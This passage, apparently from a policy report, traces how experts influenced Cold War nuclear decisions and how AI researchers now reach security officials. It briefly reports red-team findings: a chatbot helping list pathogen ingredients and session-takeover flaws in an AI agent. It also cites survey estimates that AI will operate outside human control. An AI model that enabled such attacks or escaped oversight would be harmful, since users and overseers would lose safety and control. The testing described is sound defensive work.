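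That spring Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts whether the country should build fallout shelters. Its chairman was Rowan Gaither, who also chaired RAND's board, and its members soon broadened their study to nuclear defence as a whole. They heard Wohlstetter's argument about surprise attack, and in November 1957 they warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might leave Strategic Air Command (SAC) almost completely vulnerable. They recommended spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this advice, but newspapers soon learned the main points of the secret report. The members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

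According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the highest official forecast, made in December 1957, was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The agencies gradually lowered their forecasts over the next three years. The figures below, from Bird and Bird, count launchers.

| Date | Agreed forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agreed forecast, June 1961 | Army and Navy forecast, June 1961 | Actual number |
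|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "A few" | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The true figure for 1960 may have been even lower. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* puts it at two ICBMs at the end of that year.

Each service's forecast matched its interest in the budget. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would mostly operate. The low forecasts were the closest to the truth, but officials discounted them because the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. The head of naval intelligence had also hurt his credibility by refusing for years to believe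 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

By 1960 there were good reasons to doubt the higher forecasts. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but it carried out only 25. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force on the predicted scale might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of them. An official working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range.

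But American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts decided that the lack of evidence for missiles did not mean there were none. This was reasonable up to a point, but intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command gave briefings arguing that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, and probably no photograph would have changed their minds.

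Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the joint estimates, said in a February 1961 note that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet production and deployment because the evidence was so poor. But they thought the missile was too important for them to refuse. Officials then planned budgets around the office's numbers.

In 1958, Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, took him to see the CIA's director. The CIA checked and still found only six tests. Lanphier objected that six tests could not support the official forecast of 100 or more Soviet missiles within two years. He was right about the inconsistency, but he blamed the test count when the forecast was wrong.

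Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, may have believed in it. He received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, but Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof that there was no gap came only from a satellite flight in late 1961. RAND's analysts did not realise they were relying on the high figures, because the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958 and RAND saw only the Air Force's. When they tested their conclusions against a smaller Soviet force, they tried 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

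Eisenhower knew about the disagreement. He had an aide check how the bomber forecasts had turned out, and he saw photographs from U-2 spy planes that he could not mention in public. He therefore resisted demands for a much larger build-up, but many in Congress heard mainly the Air Force's view.

Satellite photographs settled the question of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The first successful flight of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had enough coverage to estimate that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, which was still somewhat too high. Its first ICBM was a huge rocket whose fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders had deployed only a few and were waiting for a better model.

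The American build-up went ahead anyway. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. The false alarm was only one cause, since the armed services had already wanted these weapons. Some of the money also bought missiles that were harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which by Schelling's reasoning made both countries safer. But the United States did not need so many of them to match the Soviet force of 1961. The overestimate of Soviet ICBMs was also avoidable, since British intelligence used much the same evidence and forecast their numbers more accurately, though it did worse on shorter-range missiles.

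### Team B

During the 1960s the American agencies made the opposite mistake. They repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American ICBMs, but it built more than the United States. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers that included Edward Teller, proposed that a competing group should analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes three outside teams, two of which studied technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

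Pipes's team had twelve weeks. Its members explained in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had "deliberately selected" them from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Paul Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither Committee's report, was one of their advisers.

The Senate committee approved of inviting outsiders but concluded that choosing them this way had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team meant to test the official view ought to disagree with it. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap.

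Moynihan had a point, because a one-sided team can be good at finding flaws. But someone then has to weigh its case against the other side's, and the exercise was badly set up for that. The CIA sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and in December 1976 leaks gave newspapers a garbled version of Team B's case.

Team B mainly complained that the CIA practised "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. American officials generally regarded such a war as suicide. Team B argued from Soviet military writings, civil defence and weapons programmes that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

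Team B was weakest in how it treated missing evidence. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to find submarines without listening for them, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. The CIA thought the Soviets were unlikely to succeed within ten years. Team B found the absence of a system "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. The suggestion had some basis, since some Soviet submarines did carry sensors that could detect another submarine's wake. But if analysts count both finding a system and failing to find one as evidence of a threat, no discovery can lower their estimate of it. American missile submarines remained very hard to find for the rest of the Cold War.

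Team B got some forecasts wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also denied that economic troubles were holding back Soviet strategic forces, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976.

The Senate committee thought the two technical teams had done the most useful work, but Soviet archives later showed that the exercise had moved one important technical estimate in the wrong direction. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American estimates of missile accuracy with Soviet records. Accuracy is measured by the radius around the target within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. Before 1976 the agencies estimated a radius of about 470 metres for the newest Soviet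 missiles. After the exercise they lowered it to about 400 metres, but the true radius was 650 to 700 metres. For the improved missiles that followed, American analysts estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners expected 350 to 400 metres.

These differences matter because a missile silo is a small, hard target. If a warhead has an accuracy radius of *c* and destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *r*, its chance of success is about 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²). Suppose *r* is 400 metres, an invented figure. If *c* is also 400 metres, one warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo and two have a 75 per cent chance, so an attack with two warheads per silo would leave about 250 of 1,000 silos intact. If *c* is 250 metres, two warheads have a 97 per cent chance, and about 30 silos would survive.

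According to a 1981 American estimate, a well-executed Soviet attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely gained that ability in 1991. In the meantime, American politicians argued about a "window of vulnerability", and the government developed the MX missile, which could threaten Soviet silos. Even a perfect attack on the Minuteman silos would have left American missile submarines intact.

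Team B's members defended it for years. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes (1986) presented the episode as part of a shift in American strategic thinking away from the doctrine of assured destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the Team B report, argues in its introduction that American analysts still make some of the mistakes the report described.

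Team B's defenders are right about several things. The intelligence agencies had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up. New evidence in 1976 also led the CIA to double its estimate of Soviet military spending, although mostly because Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought. Team B also drew attention to the SS-20, a new missile aimed mainly at Europe and China, which became the subject of a major dispute a few years later.

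In its central claim, the team confused preparing to fight a nuclear war with expecting to gain from one. Interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* suggest that the Soviet high command understood how devastating such a war would be. Soviet officers made a similar mistake about the United States. They saw that American missile silos were close together and fairly weakly protected, and concluded that the missiles were meant for a first strike.

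Team B's influence is hard to judge. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the team had reversed the 1976 estimate. Later estimates came closer to Team B's view of Soviet aims, and several of its members took jobs under Ronald Reagan. But the Soviet build-up was real, and American military spending would probably have risen after the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan even without the team.

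### The X-ray laser

Teller was also the best-known promoter of the X-ray laser, which scientists were developing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which he had helped to found. The device would use a nuclear explosion in space to fire beams of X-rays at enemy missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. It was one of many technologies in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme that grew out of Reagan's March 1983 proposal. American planners also worried that a Soviet version could threaten American satellites.

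In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the programme, thought this was premature. He drafted a letter that changed "quantitative" to "qualitative", meaning that the physicists understood the laser less well than Teller implied, and added that nobody had yet shown the laser had a military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff did not send it.

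A year later Teller wrote to Nitze, by then a senior arms control official, and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles were launched within the module's view. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a set of calculations and had never been tried in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel preferred that he not send this one either.

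The GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an investigation by Congress's auditors, reports that Woodruff met Keyworth in February 1984 and briefed Nitze for about two hours in February 1985, so two of the officials did hear his objections in person. He never got to raise them with McFarlane or with CIA director William Casey, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed. Woodruff had also sounded much like Teller at times. In a January 1984 memorandum, he wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Scientists at the laboratory disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate, and the auditors could find no rule for when agreement counted as quantitative.

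Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist". He also said that Woodruff's letter to Nitze had improperly asked for money outside the usual channels. Congressman Pete Stark wanted the GAO to retract its report as misleading, but The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that the GAO refused. The auditors' evidence suggests that optimism about the laser was common at Livermore, but it gives much less support to the claim about the desk. When a congressional committee asked Batzel in 1986 whether any data supported that claim, he said none did.

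Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. When his complaint became public, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped Livermore win more federal funding. The measurements were less certain than they had seemed. The GAO (1986) found that Livermore's scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of their test data and rearranged some of the instruments.

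In 1987 an American Physical Society study group with access to classified information published a review of laser and particle-beam weapons. It concluded that researchers would need at least a decade of intensive work just to judge whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. For the X-ray laser, they still had to confirm many of the basic physical ideas. The Strategic Defense Initiative office called the report too pessimistic. The government ended the X-ray laser programme in the early 1990s without having produced a weapon.

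Teller's letters did not prompt SDI, because Reagan had announced it before Teller wrote them, and Reagan wanted a defence that did not rely on nuclear explosions. Their harm was probably limited to wasting money and misleading a few senior officials about what the United States might soon be able to build.

### How the six cases compare

Expert advice worked out worse in the cases of the missile gap, Team B and the X-ray laser than in those of the ABM Treaty, the test ban and the renunciation of biological weapons.

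| Case | Could anyone check the main claims? | Who paid the experts? | Did dissent reach the decision maker? | Could the government reverse the decision? | Whom did the advice suit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Partly: decoys, but not how leaders behave in a crisis | Mostly universities | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing | Senators who wanted to save money |
| Partial Test Ban | Mostly, with seismic data | Mostly universities | Yes, from the weapons laboratories | Yes, by withdrawing | Leaders who wanted to calm public anger and settle Germany |
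| Biological weapons | Partly: field trials, but not whether others would copy them | Mostly universities | Yes, from the Joint Chiefs | Yes, though slowly | A Pentagon that wanted to protect chemical weapons |
| Missile gap | Only after satellites flew | The armed services, the CIA and RAND | It reached Eisenhower, but few in Congress | Hardly: the missiles stayed for decades | The Air Force, Convair and Eisenhower's opponents |
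| Team B | Mostly only after the Cold War | Various employers, including government and universities | Yes, from the CIA | An estimate easily, a new missile less so | Opponents of arms control |
| X-ray laser | Only with secret, expensive nuclear tests | The laboratory that was building it | Two officials out of four | Yes, by ending the research | Livermore and supporters of SDI |

The clearest difference is how soon anyone could check the experts' claims. Within months, Eisenhower's scientists corrected their estimate of what seismic stations could detect. It took four years to check the claim of a missile gap and about thirty to check claims about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, by which time the United States had built weapons in response. But the successful advisers also made claims that nobody could test, including that missile defences make leaders quicker to shoot.

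Who pays an expert is a less reliable guide to whether their advice is sound. The Air Force and Livermore had a direct interest in the claims their own experts made, and most of the scientists who argued for restraint had university jobs. But the CIA had no such interest and still overestimated the Soviet missile force, and Woodruff, who disputed Teller's claims, worked for the same laboratory as Teller's closest colleagues.

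Dissenters reached somebody important in every case, so access alone did not prevent the mistakes. Eisenhower listened to the doubts about the missile gap, but Kennedy replaced him before the evidence was complete. Whether a decision can be reversed affects how much harm a mistake does more than how likely the mistake is, which is why the missile gap did more lasting damage than the X-ray laser. All six pieces of advice also suited somebody powerful, which probably helps explain why governments listened but does not distinguish good advice from bad.

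Six cases are too few to show that any of these conditions causes good or bad advice. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. These cases are also famous because something went strikingly well or badly, so they leave out advice that changed nothing and correct warnings that officials ignored. The experts who prevailed argued for restraint in the three successes and mostly for more weapons in the three failures, so the comparison doesn't show whether governments should trust advice because it can be checked or because it recommends restraint. Reassuring advice can also be wrong, as it was when forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the Soviet build-up.

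The cases aren't independent either. Teller opposed the test ban, sat on the board that proposed Team B and promoted the X-ray laser. Nitze worked on the Gaither report, advised Team B and received one of Teller's letters. Part of the pattern may come from a few forceful people in the United States who argued about the Soviet Union for thirty years.

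## How do AI researchers and companies reach security officials?

Edward Teller could write to the national security adviser about the X-ray laser because he had known senior officials for decades. Few AI researchers have connections like that, so they and their employers reach security officials by other routes, most of which need funding.

### Fellowships and appointments

A government office that can't afford a technical specialist can take a fellow whose salary an outside funder pays. The best-known source of AI fellows in Washington is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began in 2022 with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had earlier supported a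 first class of 15 fellows under its own name.

Horizon trains its fellows part-time for ten weeks and then funds them to work for one or two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Fellows earn $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to a Rutgers University notice, which lists the White House, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department among the places they have worked. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says the network has more than 100 fellows and alumni.

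The October 2023 Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. These placements are strong evidence that the fellows had access to lawmakers, but weak evidence that they influenced policy. Nobody has traced a clause in a law to a particular fellow. The offices that replied said that senators and senior staff made the decisions, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI.

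Companies pay for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed AI fellows in Congress with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, runs a cheaper programme whose fellows keep their jobs. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that the federation chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants. They work about five hours a week from September 2026 to February 2027 for $5,000. Each writes a memo proposing a policy and then looks for officials who might adopt it. The federation's advertisement, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, promises to teach fellows to "identify policy windows", a concept from John Kingdon's theory of how ideas become policy. The fellows will not present their memos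 in Washington until February 2027, so the programme has no results yet.

Other experts take government jobs. Besides Paul Christiano's move to CAISI, Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist at UK AISI, and Jade Leung left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil.

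The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University used it to join the Biden White House, where he advised on AI. He told the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*) that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Donald Trump had hired AI experts in the same way. An appointee can usually do more than a fellow, because the job comes with authority over budgets, staff or drafts. But American appointees often leave with the president who hired them, which limits the lasting influence Peter Haas expected experts in government posts to have.

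### Think tanks and their funders

Buchanan had been one of the first fellows at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it funded the center because it thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. It took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig that it had also paid to publicise.

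Open Philanthropy chose to fund people whom security officials already trusted. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former Pentagon cyber official. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that useful advice on advanced AI might not be possible yet, and that drawing officials' attention to the subject might lead them to regulate too early.

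Matheny left for the Biden White House in 2021 and became president of the RAND Corporation in 2022. Open Philanthropy then began to fund RAND's work on AI and biosecurity, and always let Matheny decide how to spend the money.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the centre |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
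| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support, especially for work on security and AI |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | A policy training programme and a research fund |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | The training programme and research fund |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
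| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Several programmes, including a centre for China studies |

These grants come to about $102 million for CSET and $37 million for RAND. Politico reported the RAND grant of May 2023, and the other figures come from the funder's records, including Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. RAND still gets most of its income from government, as it did when the Air Force paid for its nuclear studies, but some of its AI work now depends on a private foundation's money.

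Critics told Politico that this money was distorting the debate. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that lawmakers might not know who was paying for the advice. CSET replied that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and RAND said that its rules stop any funder from influencing its findings. Open Philanthropy pointed out that many of the groups it funds don't share its worries about catastrophe.

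Even if the replies are all true, they may not answer the critics. A funder can influence a debate without interfering with a report, because it can decide which organisations are large enough to take part. Open Philanthropy's support for CSET did not depend only on its trust in Matheny, though. It had warned that it would reconsider its support if he left, but it gave the centre $38.9 million a few months after he did. Whether the grants also served the AI companies is a separate question about conflicts of interest.

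The best evidence that think tanks affected policy is RAND's role in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In a letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee said RAND had admitted helping the White House draft the order. RAND said it had given initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts.

### The National Security Commission on AI

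Congress sometimes asks outsiders to write policy for it. In August 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with 15 members. Congressional leaders and committee members chose 12 of them, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Oracle's Safra Catz, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Google's Andrew Moore all served while working for companies that sold computing to the government. Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET.

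The commission met in private at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings to the public.

The commission sent Congress recommendations in batches, with draft legal text that committees could copy into the annual defence bill. The bill that became law in January 2021 included three measures that resembled the commission's proposals. It put the Pentagon's AI centre under the deputy secretary of defence, set up a steering committee on emerging technology and created a task force to plan shared computing for academic researchers.

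In its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." It asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026, and to found an academy to train civil servants in digital skills. Congress had done neither when the commission closed that October.

The commission's influence is easier to document than any fellowship's, because provisions similar to its proposals later became law. But Congress had picked most of its members, and some proposals had other supporters, such as the Stanford academics who were already campaigning for shared computing. The proposals that became law were also fairly cheap changes to how the government was organised, while the expensive ones mostly had to wait.

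### Reports, briefings and training

Researchers can also write directly for the people who make security policy. Two of the best-known examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Most such writing is much less public. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another philanthropic network. According to Politico, he wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

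That September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI, particularly in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened. By then Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing scheme, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also publicly asked Congress for one, so the timing doesn't show where the senators got the idea.

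Training programmes try to teach officials enough to judge such advice for themselves. In July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on nuclear and digital security, took the first participants in its AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator to the San Francisco Bay Area for five days. The programme is for mid-career national security professionals. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) describes how the institute designed the week. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) argues that people who build AI and people who make nuclear policy urgently need to understand each other's work. It is too early to know whether the week changed how any participants do their jobs.

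What officials learn depends partly on who designs the course. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* describes classes on Capitol Hill with free meals and a $1,500 stipend. The right-leaning foundation's syllabus covers competition with China over chips, "energy dominance" and the effects of superintelligence on children and families. A graduate of this course might agree with a nuclear official back from California that superintelligence is important, but disagree about what the government should do.

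### Tests and demonstrations

A physical demonstration can hold officials' attention better than a memo. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the biochemist Rocco Casagrande had gone to the White House in the spring of 2023 with a box of test tubes. The tubes held ingredients that an AI chatbot had helped him identify and that someone with the right skills could turn into a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic had hired his firm to test its model, Claude. The demonstration made an abstract danger easy to grasp, but it showed only that the chatbot could help an expert list the ingredients. It didn't show whether a beginner could have made the pathogen, which was the more important question.

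Formal testing gives officials better evidence. In August 2024 CAISI, under its original name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which together let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is unusually clear evidence that testing changed a company's product, but it doesn't show an effect on government strategy. The British ministers' letter about Mythos is a better example of test results reaching policy.

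Test results also meet the standard that best separated good advice from bad in the nuclear cases, because another team can usually repeat a test within months. But a government can test a model before release only if the company agrees to hand it over.

### Defence contracts

Companies also meet security officials as suppliers. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's models had been available on some classified networks since late 2024 through Amazon and Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies. Company engineers with security clearances can learn how officers use a model and what they want from the next one, but outside researchers rarely can.

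A supplier can also try to set terms for how the government uses its AI. In early 2026, contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that within a few months, members of Congress introduced three bills to write the company's restrictions into law. Anthropic's refusal to sign put the subject on Congress's agenda, although it did not persuade the Pentagon.

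The Pentagon had already published its reasoning in its January 2026 AI strategy, which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It used the AI safety community's own term, "alignment", to explain why it would not wait for the alignment problem to be solved.

### Lobbying and elections

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter what they spent, which subjects they raised and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, but not what they said. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million. That is still much less than the $24 million Meta spent in 2024, although Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

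Campaign groups raised far more for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single set of light national rules instead of many state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. The former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

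The effect of this money is hard to measure. Donors often support candidates who already agree with them or would have won anyway, and a lobbyist's report doesn't show whether an official changed a decision. The campaign groups were fighting mostly over state and federal regulation, so any influence on military or intelligence policy was probably indirect.

### What security practitioners believe

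If this contact has worked, some of the experts' concerns should be common among security officials. IST tried to find out what officials think through a 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with it, and funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

IST invited 350 people and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 per cent of them had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 47 per cent of those had served in the Pentagon. Each answered more than 70 questions on AI's risks and benefits, its likely progress, warfare and policy, with optional sections on cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online.

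| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Greatest threats to US national security (top three choices) | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, flaws in AI systems' own security 39%, people gradually handing decisions to AI 39% |
| AI with roughly human-level general abilities | 63% expect it by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
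| AI and US–China relations | 54% think AI will raise the risk of escalation |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | 96% want a human to make any decision to use them |
| Weapons that kill without human authorisation | 56% want a ban |
| Biggest gaps in defending against AI threats | Speed of response 59%, laws and regulation 48%, coordination with companies 38% |

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, led with the most striking result, that some 87 per cent of respondents put the chance of AI escaping human control within ten years at 10 per cent or more. The respondents are clearly concerned, but they disagree on how likely this is. A quarter put the chance at 15 per cent or less, and another quarter at 75 per cent or more.

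Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found that 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. They write that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, which slightly overstates the result because the 61 per cent also counts anyone whose estimate equals their limit.

The survey's main limit is that IST recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. IST acknowledges that people who already care about AI policy may be overrepresented, and more than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The sample therefore represents officials and advisers who had already encountered the AI debate rather than the whole security establishment. IST also surveyed each person only once, so the results can't show whether experts persuaded respondents or respondents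 had reached the same views through their own work.

In their written answers, respondents broadly agreed that the government has too few technical experts of its own and depends on suppliers whose claims it can't check. They also thought the security community underestimates how fast AI is improving. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They disagreed about whether officials are too frightened of AI or not frightened enough.

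The survey itself has since become a way to reach officials. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a meeting where the institute discussed the results with people from all three groups.

### Who can use which channel

An independent researcher can apply for a fellowship, join a think tank, testify if a committee invites them, or send a memo to anyone who will read it. These routes are easy to try, but the people who choose fellows, fund think tanks and invite witnesses can keep a researcher out. Independent researchers can also test a model once it is on sale, but any danger they find is then already in a model the public can use. They can test more thoroughly if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

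Anyone who can afford to lobby may do so, but American charities may do only a limited amount and may not support or oppose candidates at all. Most think tanks and many safety groups are charities, so the safety side needs separate organisations to take part in elections, and donors who will give up their tax deduction to fund them.

Independent researchers can tell officials what they think of a new model, but only AI companies can put a frontier model on a classified network or let a government test one before release. Outside evaluators such as METR can study an unreleased model if its developer agrees, usually on the developer's terms.

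## Which government decisions on AI have experts changed?

Experts may have played a large part in four American decisions on AI. The first came in October 2022, when the government restricted China's access to advanced chips. By that year, several people who had recently written about AI at think tanks were working in Joe Biden's White House. The other three are Biden's 2023 executive order and the security memorandum that followed it, Donald Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, and a series of measures in the summer of 2026 that began with one model, Anthropic's Mythos.

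### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The department calculated this score by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training AI, can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The department also restricted sales of the machines Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves.

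Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower connections, which it could still sell in China. A year later the department removed connection speed from its criteria, which brought the A800 under the controls too.

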